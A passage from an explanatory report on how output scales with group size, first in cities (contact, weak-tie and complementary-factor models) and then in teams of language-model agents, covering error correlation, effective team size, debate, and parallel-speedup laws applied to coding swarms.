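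The Brazilian estimate for contacts is less reliable than the Portuguese one. The data came from a single operator, whose number of users grew as N^1.29, so it covered a larger share of the population in larger cities. Alencar and colleagues counted only contacts between these users, and assumed that coverage did not affect the number of contacts per user. But if people chose operators without regard to their friends, doubling the operator's share would double the contacts recorded per user. Correcting for that would turn the estimated rise in contacts per person, N^0.19, into a slight fall, N^−0.10. The true exponent is probably between these two, since friends often have reasons to share an operator. In Portugal, coverage had no consistent trend with city size, so this problem should not affect the exponent much.

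Neither study shows that contacts cause wealth. People in a prosperous city may have more reasons to call and travel, and more money to do so.

### Rare ties between distant groups

Arbesman, Kleinberg and Strogatz (2008), in *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities*, proposed a model in which a call to a neighbour and a call to someone in another industry can differ in value, whereas a simple count of contacts weights them equally. They arranged a city's residents in a tree, in which households combine into blocks, blocks into neighbourhoods, and so on up to the whole city. The social distance between two people, d, is the number of levels from either person up to the smallest group that contains both.

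Suppose that each group contains two smaller ones. The model then has three ingredients:

- The number of people at distance d grows as 2^d.
- The chance of a tie with any one of them falls as 2^(−φd), where φ measures how quickly ties become rare.
- The value of each tie changes as 2^(λd), where λ is positive if distant ties are more productive.

Multiplying the three gives the output that a person can expect from ties at distance d, which is proportional to 2^((1 + λ − φ)d). A city of N people has log₂N levels. If 1 + λ − φ is positive, the most distant levels contribute the most, output per person grows as N^(1 + λ − φ), and the exponent for the city is

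β = 2 + λ − φ

If 1 + λ − φ is negative, each further level adds less than the one before. The total per person then settles at a constant, and city output grows linearly.

Arbesman and colleagues ran an example with φ = 1.1 and λ = 0.3, for which the formula gives an exponent of 1.2. At distance 1, a person has 0.93 ties on average, each worth 1.23 units, for a total of 1.15 units. A person averages only half a tie to the 1,024 people at distance 10, but each of those ties is worth 8 units, so together they contribute 4 units. As this city grows, the number of ties per person approaches a fixed limit, but output still grows superlinearly because the average tie becomes more valuable.

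The idea draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on weak ties. He argued that residents of Boston's West End failed to stop the demolition of their neighbourhood because they had strong ties within small groups but few ties between them. Charlestown, a similar district with more connections between groups, organised successfully. This comparison illustrates the mechanism, but it is weak evidence because it covers only two neighbourhoods.

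The model can produce superlinear output even if distant ties are no more valuable than close ones. If λ is 0 and φ is 0.85, the number of ties grows with the city and β is 1.15. Arbesman's indirect estimate put λ close to zero, which suggests that growth in the number of ties matters more than the extra value of distant ones.

Ribeiro and Rybski show that models based on physical distance lead to a similar condition. Output is superlinear if contact declines slowly enough with distance that people still interact across the whole city. If contact declines too steeply, each person interacts only with people nearby, and output grows only in proportion to the number of local areas.

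### Missing collaborators and missing skills

Some activities need more than a pair of people. Yang, Papachristos and Abrams (2017), in *Modeling the origin of urban output scaling laws*, proposed that larger cities make it easier to find all the collaborators a project requires. In Ribeiro and Rybski's summary, if contacts per person grow as N^κ and a project needs q partners, then

β = 1 + qκ

With the Portuguese value of κ = 0.12, the exponent is 1 for work that a person can do alone, 1.12 for work that needs one partner, and 1.24 for work that needs two. This could explain why different outputs have different exponents. Yang and colleagues found strong support for the model in data on seven types of crime, although their full model predicts a curve that is not exactly a power law.

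*Explaining the Prevalence, Scaling and Variance of Urban Phenomena* (Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2016) offers a rival explanation that doesn't rely on contact counts. It starts from the idea that an activity may require many complementary factors. An inventor, for example, might need a machinist, a patent lawyer, a laboratory and a supplier of unusual parts, and will fail if any is missing.

Suppose an activity has M possible factors. A person needs the city to supply any given factor with probability q, and the city can supply it with probability z. The person fails on that factor only by needing it where the city lacks it, which has probability q(1 − z). The expected number of successes in a city is therefore

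Y = N[1 − q(1 − z)]^M

For example, an activity might have 20 factors, with a person having a 50% chance of needing each one from the city. If a city of 100,000 people supplies 90% of the factors, about 36% of its residents can succeed. If a city of a million supplies 93.5%, about 52% can. This small gain in variety raises output per head by more than 40%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.16.

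To obtain a power law, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues assume that z rises with the logarithm of population, z = z₀ + s ln N. When few factors are missing, this gives

β ≈ 1 + Mqs

They justify the logarithm with models of cultural evolution, in which larger populations generate more variants and keep the most useful ones. The superlinear growth cannot continue forever, because z cannot exceed 1. At z = 1, the city supplies everything, so everyone succeeds and output grows in proportion to population.

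*Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) notes that the model predicts larger exponents for activities that require more factors. This could explain why patents tend to have larger exponents than wages, but the reason might instead be that patents need more collaborators. Total output alone can't separate the two explanations, so a better test would compare cities of the same size that differ in either the range of available skills or the number of contacts per resident. To test their own model, Arbesman and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether cities that produce more than expected for their size also have different patterns of social ties.

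### The general condition for superlinear output

The contact models leave out what people produce alone and what each contact costs. Both can be added to the common formula. If a member of a group produces a alone and has k(N) contacts, each worth b and costing c, total output is

Y = N[a + (b − c)k(N)]

With a, b and c fixed, output per member rises only if b exceeds c and k(N) keeps growing. The table gives output per member for a = 10, b = 3 and c = 1, except in the last row, where c = 3.2. In every row but the first, members could have 5, 10 and 20 contacts at the three sizes.

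| Contacts | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | β from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 per member | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Growing, all useful | 20 | 30 | 50 | 1.22 |
| Growing, but members stop at 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Growing, but only the first 10 are useful | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0.82 |
| Growing, but each costs more than it is worth | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0.88 |

When each member has a fixed number of contacts, members produce more than they would alone, but total output grows only linearly with group size. In the third row, growth looks superlinear between 10 and 100 members, then becomes linear once additional contacts stop helping. In the fourth row, members keep putting effort into contacts that no longer help, so output per member falls as the group grows.

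The formula also shows how much of the urban pattern contacts could explain. If k grows as N^κ, the exponent at any given size is

β = 1 + κ × (share of output that comes from contacts, after costs)

With κ = 0.12, contacts would have to account for all of a city's output to produce an exponent of 1.12. If they accounted for half, the exponent would be 1.06. Bettencourt's model leaves out individual production, but many people do work that would be worth nearly as much in a smaller town. Either useful contacts grow faster than the contacts in the phone records, or something else, such as differences in skills, also raises the exponent.

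The value of a contact can also change with city size. In the first Arbesman example, the number of contacts per member, k, levels off, but the value of each contact, b, keeps rising because more of the ties reach distant groups. Superlinear output then requires the total net value of a member's contacts, (b − c)k, to keep growing.

In Bettencourt's model, the energy lost in transport grows as N^(7/6), as output does, so size alone doesn't make the losses exceed output. The balance between the two depends on G. Net output is highest when G is about an eighth of the level at which transport losses would cancel all the gains, and above that level the city may break up into separate regions.

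## How shared errors limit the gain from adding agents

Agents that run on the same model start with the same knowledge and gaps, so an extra agent may only repeat what the team already has. By contrast, a newcomer to a city often brings something new because residents differ in training and experience.

### Why copies of one model repeat each other

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic found several cases of agents making the same choices. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model came online at the same time to make a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that left the subject open, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each member of a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either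 a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies with the same prompt draw from the same probabilities, so many of them can make the same choice without communicating. If each of 30 agents has a 60% chance of picking a certain branch name, about 18 will pick it. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and often different models.

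Training can make the errors of a model's copies more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares an open model, Tulu 3, before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. It measures error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if agents make mistakes independently and 1 if they always make the same ones. On two-choice questions, ρ between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the one with 70 billion.

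Adding randomness helps only up to a point. Begin and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. When they raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, ρ for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy hardly changed. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from 69% to 62%.

### Effective team size

To derive a formula for effective team size, the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence as the actual team, suppose that each of N agents is right with probability p and that every pair has the same error correlation ρ. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of one agent's result is p(1−p). The variance of the team's average is

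[p(1−p)/N] × [1 + (N−1)ρ]

If the agents are independent, the second bracket equals 1. Otherwise each agent's errors tend to recur among the N−1 others, so averaging removes less of the noise. A team of N_eff independent agents would have a variance of p(1−p)/N_eff. Setting the two variances equal gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same correction because ten people from one household provide less information than ten people from ten households. For 30 agents with ρ = 0.5, the formula gives an N_eff of 30/15.5, or about 1.9. As the team grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so a team with this correlation can't supply more evidence than two independent agents, however large it gets.

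| ρ | N_eff of 10 agents | N_eff of 30 agents | N_eff of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Begin and colleagues observed this levelling off in simulated prediction markets, where copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to questions. Effective team size stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. The markets were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single agent.

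ρ can be high even when agents don't influence each other. When copies of a model answer separately, ρ measures how much the difficulty varies between questions, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 easy two-choice questions and a 10% chance on each of 50 hard ones. Its copies answer every question independently, but ρ across all 100 questions is 0.64 because they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. A large team that votes gets nearly all of the easy questions right and nearly all of the hard ones wrong, so it scores about 50%, which is also the average score of a single agent.

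### Measuring effective team size in debates

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026), by the same two researchers, tests how a team's effective size changes as the team grows. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, in which people pulled less hard on average in larger groups.

Their main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran teams of 1 to 30 agents on three sets of questions:

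- MMLU-Hard has 724 four-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-choice science questions at graduate level.
- GSM-Hard has 1,017 arithmetic word problems, which the agents answer with a number.

Every agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer became the team's answer. In the debate condition, each agent read all its teammates' previous answers before each revision. In the self-correction condition, it read only its own previous answer, formatted as if it came from a teammate. In the noise condition, it read agents' answers to unrelated questions.

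The main measure was the diversity of the final answers. If a share p_v of the team gives answer v, then

H = −Σ p_v log₂ p_v and N_eff = 2^H

This gives 1 if all agents agree, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and N if every answer is different. Bertalanič and Fortuna then modelled the correlation in a team of N agents as

ρ = cN^(−γ)

Here c sets the level of the correlation, and γ, the correlation decay exponent, sets how fast it falls as the team grows. (They write this exponent as β.) Putting this into the formula for effective team size gives three kinds of growth:

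- **Hard ceiling (γ = 0):** correlation stays constant, and N_eff can never exceed 1/c.
- **Sublinear (γ between 0 and 1):** N_eff keeps growing, roughly as N^γ/c. At γ = 0.25, a large team must become 16 times larger to double its effective size.
- **Linear (γ of 1 or more):** N_eff grows in proportion to N.

They fitted this model to 44 combinations of model, task and condition, and none reached linear growth. Debate produced a hard ceiling in every case. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted ceiling was about 1.2 on both multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on GSM-Hard. With 30 agents, they observed these effective sizes:

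| Questions | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

The values above 6 on GSM-Hard overstate the evidence, because agents can get a sum wrong in many ways, and six different wrong answers provide no more information about the right one than a single wrong answer does. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how often agents were right or wrong together, every condition on GSM-Hard had a ceiling, which was about 1.4 for self-correction and noise and 1.1 for debate.

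Answer diversity can also understate how much independent evidence the agents provide. Suppose each agent is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and all mistakes lead to the same wrong answer. The entropy formula gives an effective size of about 1.2 for a large team, even though ρ is 0. This complicates the finding that stronger models have lower ceilings, such as 1.00 for Qwen3-8B in its long-reasoning mode. That model answered 87% of MMLU-Hard correctly on its own, so its copies agreed partly because they were right.

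### Why debate adds little

On GSM-Hard, accuracy rose from 10% for a single agent to 26% for 30 debating agents, but teams of 30 reached 28% when agents corrected their own answers without seeing their teammates'. The prompts asked for an answer before the reasoning, so the agents probably got their first real chance to work through the problem in the revision rounds. Fortuna and Bertalanič's later experiments with 13 models support this explanation. On GSM8K, an easier set of arithmetic problems, revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points with one teammate and 26.6 points with 29.

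Debate helps individual agents. In teams of ten on MMLU-Hard, agents in a wrong minority switched to a correct majority answer 89% of the time, but agents in a correct minority also switched to a wrong majority answer 60% of the time. With 30 agents on GPQA Diamond, debate ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 48% of questions, compared with 11% in the noise condition. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and this conformity can also be a safety problem.

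Letting agents read fewer teammates slows this convergence but may not prevent it. Bertalanič and Fortuna model an agent that holds a minority answer and has a chance α of switching for each teammate it reads who holds the majority answer. If most of the team already agrees and each agent reads k teammates in each of τ rounds, the remaining disagreement shrinks by a factor of about

(1−α)^(kτ)

The effect depends only on kτ, the number of teammates each agent reads times the number of rounds, so reading two teammates for six rounds should have the same effect as reading four for three. On GSM-Hard with ten agents, final agreement under these two arrangements differed by only 0.03 on a scale where 1 is full consensus.

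### Forecasts from small teams

If correlation follows such a simple rule, a small pilot should predict how a large team will behave. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted c and γ to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents and used them to forecast effective size for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5% and 12% for the three main models, compared with more than 30% for an ordinary power law. In the GSM-Hard debates, they forecast an effective size of 1.72 for 30 agents and measured 1.79. A developer could therefore test a few agents to find out whether adding copies is likely to supply more independent evidence.

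Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral in one team raised the fitted ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.7 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA Diamond. The effective sizes observed with 30 agents rose less, to 1.34, 2.25 and 1.27. The pilot method's forecasts were least reliable for mixed teams, which seem the most promising kind, and were off by 27% on average.

The results may not carry over to the agents companies now use for long tasks. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran only as a single agent. The agents had identical roles and no tools, so they could not look up new information or run code to check an answer. Nearly all the tasks were short questions with one correct answer, and no team had more than 30 members.

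### Shared bias and shared sources

Numerical estimates should suit large teams better than multiple-choice questions, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, November 2026) tested this with 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. It measured errors in powers of ten.

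They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to the single answer. If μ is the model's overall bias, A the variance of the common part and B the variance of the rest, the average squared error of a team of N is

μ² + A + B/N

Adding agents shrinks only the last term. For the typical model, the common part accounted for 91% of the variance, so 30 agents were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Teams of 30 reduced the average error by 1.7%, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate among five agents cut the spread of their answers by 93% but left their common error unchanged.

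Agents can also share errors because they read the same source. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), language-model agents wrote reports on synthetic documents, and a program combined the reports into an estimate with a margin of error. When the program treated 32 reports on one document as independent, the margin of error included the true value only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single report. Spreading the reports over more independent documents closed the gap.

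Bara also proved that no method can reliably determine from the reports alone whether agreement comes from independent evidence or from repetition. Two agents may describe the same document in very different words, and two independent investigations may produce almost identical reports. A system that combines agents' findings therefore needs a record of where each finding came from.

### Which kinds of diversity help

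In February 2026, Yang, Qu and colleagues, in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, asked how much a team gains when its members differ. They describe a team by its number of effective channels, meaning independent sources of useful information. In their model, each new channel uncovers any missing piece of evidence with probability α, so after K channels the expected share of the initial uncertainty that remains is at most

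(1−α)^K

With α = 0.3, one channel leaves up to 70% of the uncertainty, four leave up to 24%, and eight leave up to 6%. Even a perfectly diverse team has diminishing returns on a single question, because each added channel has less uncertainty left to remove.

To estimate the number of channels without knowing the right answers, they convert each agent's full response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings point in similar directions. They put the similarities between all pairs of vectors into a matrix and scale it so that its eigenvalues, λ, add up to 1. The estimate is

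K* = 2^(−Σ λ log₂ λ)

K* is 1 if all n responses point in the same direction and n if they are all at right angles to each other. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 count as about 1.2 channels.

Yang and colleagues compared four types of team on seven sets of questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agents in a team were identical or differed in assigned persona (such as a mathematician or a logician), model, or both. When the agents voted on answers, 16 identical agents answered 65.3% of questions correctly, while two agents that differed in both model and persona answered 67.7% correctly. The best team of this kind reached 76.9%. Results were similar when the agents debated instead.

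This is the strongest evidence here for diversity, but the baseline favors mixed teams. The score for identical agents is an average over three models, so a mixed team can beat it without beating copies of the best model. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared mixed teams with copies of the best model on Fermi problems. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams built from just one of those models. Yet none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Mixing is most useful when several models are about equally good or when no one knows which is best.

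Different models also share many errors. In the experiments of Begin and colleagues, ten agents from different model families would have an effective size of about 2.2, compared with 1.4 for copies of one model. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three different models. Combining the models raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, but could have raised it by about 9 points if their errors had been independent.

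Making agents differ does not always make them more accurate. Yang and colleagues found that, on a set of school science questions, personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Using different models raised K* only to 1.25 but accuracy to 83.8%.

To explain this, Yang and colleagues calculated K* separately for the agents that answered correctly and those that answered incorrectly. The most accurate teams had more diversity among their correct reasoning paths than among their incorrect ones. They concluded that only diversity among correct paths reliably helps. Different valid solutions to a problem support the same answer, while a persona that introduces new mistakes increases diversity but provides no further evidence for that answer.

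High accuracy may itself explain part of this pattern. An accurate team has more correct responses than incorrect ones, and a larger set of responses has more room to vary, which could raise K* for the correct group. Separating correct from incorrect responses also requires knowing the right answers, so a team cannot use this split to choose its members while working on a new problem.

### What effective team size leaves out

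Effective team size cannot grow superlinearly in the way a count of patents or proofs can. It exceeds N only if ρ is negative, meaning one agent tends to be right where another is wrong. In a team of 30, the average correlation cannot be lower than −1/29, or about −0.03, because the variance of the team's average would otherwise be negative. Bertalanič and Fortuna at one point call a correlation decay exponent above 1 "super-linear", but they prove that effective team size then only approaches N.

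The formula also assumes that the team averages its members' answers, but some tasks need only one agent to succeed. On GSM8K, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a single agent was right 34% of the time before any revision. With 30 agents, at least one was right on 54% of the questions, but voting achieved almost none of this 20-point gain. A team that can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program or checking a proof, can benefit from many more agents than a team that votes.

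*When Agents Disagree* (2026) expresses this with a number s, which measures how well a team selects among its members' answers:

expected quality = s × (quality of the best answer) + (1−s) × (average quality)

At s = 1 the team always picks its best answer, so another attempt can only help. At s = 0 it does no better than picking at random, so adding agents weaker than the current average makes the team's expected result worse.

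Repeated attempts at the same problem do not produce superlinear growth, even if the system always picks a correct answer when an agent has found one. If each agent independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is 1 − (1−p)^N. At p = 10%, that is 19% for two agents and 96% for 30, so each extra agent adds less than the one before. Output per agent would rise with team size only if agents made each other more productive, for instance by sharing tools or building on each other's results.

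Agents can also divide a large task instead of all answering the same question. Thirty agents that write different parts of a program can produce far more than two agents, even if their votes on a single question would be worth fewer than two independent votes. The agents in Anthropic's bug-hunting swarm shared a model yet kept finding new vulnerabilities, probably in part because they could look in different places. Shared errors still affect such teams, because an agent that reviews the work of another copy of the same model may overlook the same mistake.

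## How task dependencies and coordination costs limit speed

When agents divide a task, they often have to wait for one another. One agent can't test a function before another has written it, and someone has to combine the finished parts. Computer scientists faced this problem decades ago when they split programs among many processors, and their formulas also apply to agents.

### Amdahl's law

A team's speed-up is the time one agent needs for a task divided by the time the team needs. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the steps a program must run one after another limit its speed-up.

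Let p be the parallelisable fraction, the share of the work that different agents can do at the same time. The rest, 1−p, takes as long as before, while N agents finish the parallel part in 1/N of the time. This gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/N)

Suppose a task takes one agent 100 minutes, and 90% of the work can be split evenly among agents. Ten agents need 10 minutes for the part that can't be split and 9 minutes for the rest, so they finish 5.3 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents still need just over 10 minutes.

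| Agents | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 9.91 | 91.0 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 | 100 |

If output means tasks finished per hour, the scaling exponent β is the slope of this curve on logarithmic axes. At p = 0.9, the slope is 0.90 for one agent, 0.47 for ten and 0.08 for a hundred. It never exceeds 1, so a superlinear speed-up would have to break one of the law's assumptions. The law assumes that coordination takes no time, which overstates the speed of most teams. It also assumes that workers are no faster in a team than alone, although occasionally they are.

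### When the job grows with the team

John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors often take on a larger problem instead of solving the same one faster. His law therefore starts from the time the team spends. Suppose N agents work for an hour, with 6 minutes of serial steps and 54 minutes of parallel work. One agent would need 6 + 54N minutes for the same job. If q is the parallel share of the team's own time, then

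speed-up = (1−q) + qN

If parallel work takes up 90% of a hundred agents' running time (q = 0.9), Gustafson's law gives a speed-up of 90.1. Amdahl's law gives only 9.2 when parallel work takes up 90% of a single agent's running time (p = 0.9). The results differ because they describe different jobs. If one agent did the hundred-agent job alone, it would spend about 99.9% of its time on the parallel work, and with that fraction Amdahl's law also gives 90.1.

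Which law is more useful depends on the task. Gustafson's law better fits Anthropic's bug-hunting swarm, which could have searched more projects with more agents, while Amdahl's law better fits a team that must reproduce one library, because the amount of work is fixed. Even under Gustafson's law, growth is not superlinear, since the speed-up per agent starts at 1 and falls towards q as agents are added.

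Gustafson's law assumes that the serial part stays the same size as the job grows. This seems doubtful for software, because a program with ten times as many parts usually takes longer to plan and assemble. If the serial part grows in proportion to the job, the speed-up has the same limit as under Amdahl's law.

### When coordination makes a larger team slower

In both laws, an extra agent may be useless but never slows the team down. Neil Gunther's universal scalability law adds the cost of keeping every member up to date with every other:

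speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N−1) + δN(N−1))

The constant σ measures how much agents wait for things that only one of them can use at a time, such as the main copy of the code. The constant δ is the time each agent spends keeping up with each teammate, as a share of the time one agent would need for the whole job. If δ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law with σ = 1−p.

N(N−1) is twice the number of possible pairs, which count here as a cost and not as a source of new ideas.

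Suppose a job takes one agent 1,000 minutes, σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, so each agent spends one minute on each teammate.

| Agents | Divided work (minutes) | Waiting | Keeping up with teammates | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 199 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 33 | 97 | 29 | 159 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 99 | 208 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 999 | 1,100 | 0.9 |

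The fastest team has √((1−σ)/δ) members, which is 30 in this example. A thousand agents would take longer than a single agent. If each agent needed four minutes per teammate instead of one, the fastest team would have 15 members.

The law is hard to test because its two free constants let it fit many curves. Only measurements on both sides of the peak can show whether it describes a team well, and most experiments with agents have used only small teams.

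### Coding teams of up to five agents

*Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of one to five agents with the predictions of Amdahl's law. The figures here come from the March preprint. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in November 2026, with an abstract that presents the agreement with laws like Amdahl's more firmly than the preprint did.

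Each team wrote 20 short Python functions for a mathematics library, a sales analysis or a program that draws vector graphics. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers varied p by arranging some functions in a chain, where each needed the one before it.

| Task | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | p | Amdahl's law, five agents | Limit if agents work alongside the chain |
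|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The values in the last column follow from the design of the tasks if every function takes equally long to write. Amdahl's law assumes that nothing else happens during the serial steps, but in these tasks the other agents could write independent functions while one agent worked through the chain. The speedup could therefore exceed the law's prediction.

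In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the agents started. Parallel tasks generally gained most from extra agents, as Amdahl's law predicts, although the results depended on the model. The measured speed-up on parallel tasks was 2.19, significantly below the law's prediction. On serial tasks, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent, a time saving of about 12%, but used 5.83 times as many tokens.

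In the second experiment, agents chose their own functions and discussed who would do what. The median speed-up across all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but were no faster.

Conflicts explain part of the loss. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, or started functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned on three. Self-organised teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work.

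Agents also used tokens on messages that did not advance the task. In one Gemini run on a mixed task, 45% of replies were of this kind, including congratulations to a teammate and an offer to "stand by and cheer them on". A Claude agent waiting for another agent sent the same status message in 13 consecutive rounds.

The one advantage of self-organised teams was that they coped better with slow members. When each agent has a fixed assignment, everyone may have to wait for the slowest. The slowest agent took 2.64 seconds longer than average in the median round with assigned work, and 1.42 seconds longer when free agents could pick up unfinished functions. The gap grew with team size under both arrangements.

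The comparison probably overstates how well both kinds of team performed. The assigned teams started with a perfect plan, because a program that already knew every dependency had divided the work. A lead agent would have needed time and tokens to work out that plan, and might have got it wrong. The researchers repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and excluded those that still failed. All 91 repeats were for self-organised teams. The agents also reported when a function was complete, and no program checked that it passed its tests.

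A later study, *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), tested teams of five agents on analysing data, fixing bugs and extending a library. Agents overwrote each other's work 35.4 times per run in teams of equals and 22.8 times in teams where a leader planned and handed out the work. A third design, LATTE, reduced this to 4.3 times by keeping a shared chart of all subtasks and their dependencies.

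The chart also shows how many agents a task can use at a given moment. An agent can start only a subtask whose prerequisites are complete, so any agents beyond the number of ready subtasks have nothing to do. LATTE left such agents inactive, and its average agent worked in only 48.7% of rounds. The teams of equals kept every agent active in every round, but the extra activity saved no time and used nearly three times as many tokens. Their successful runs averaged 3.7 minutes and 419,000 tokens, compared with 3.5 minutes and 148,000 tokens for LATTE.

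That study had no single-agent design for comparison, so we can't calculate a speed-up from it. But the same reasoning applies to much larger teams. A project can keep a thousand agents busy only if it has about a thousand subtasks ready at any moment.

### Conflicts over shared code with up to 80 agents

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments included much larger teams working on a project with many dependencies. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game's code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the main version only when someone merges it.

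Agents merged a smaller share of pull requests as the swarms grew, and the drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Newer models merged most of their changes. To find out how, Anthropic measured what proportion of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. This proportion was low for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which had few conflicts mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and merged a high share of their changes.

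An agent that keeps to its own files reduces δ, the term in Gunther's law for the overhead of keeping up with teammates. But it also loses the chance to improve or reuse its teammates' code, and in the urban models, superlinear output comes from such interactions. Sonnet 5's result suggests that better models can share code with fewer conflicts, but it comes from one model in one experiment.

Telling agents how to organise hardly helped. Anthropic tried instructing them to form teams, prescribing specific teams such as programming and art direction, and setting up a hierarchy under a "CEO" agent. All three led to similar results, and the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

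Total output can rise even as the share of changes that are merged falls. Suppose 10 agents propose 100 changes and merge 90% of them, while 80 agents propose 800 and merge 30%. The larger group merges 240 changes and the smaller group merges 90, so output grows roughly as the number of agents to the power of 0.47, much slower than linearly. Merged changes are a poor measure of value here, though, because the games were hardly playable.

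### Teams that work in sequence

Some teams pass work from one agent to the next instead of dividing it, so extra agents cannot make them faster. Later agents are meant to correct or improve what earlier ones wrote. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li et al., May 2026) tested this with one to eight agents. The agents took turns over three rounds, and each read the whole conversation before replying. The first agent then wrote the final answer.

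This design explains why token use grew with the square of team size. N agents write 3N messages over the three rounds, and an agent reads every earlier message before writing a new one, for a total of 3N(3N−1)/2 readings. That is 66 readings for four agents and 276 for eight.

The typical rise and fall in accuracy appeared only with models of 70 or 72 billion parameters. With models of 7 or 8 billion, every added agent tended to make the results worse. Accuracy may decline after the peak because larger teams produce longer conversations, and models handle long texts less well. Li and colleagues tested this by adding neutral filler to keep the total length the same for every team size. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

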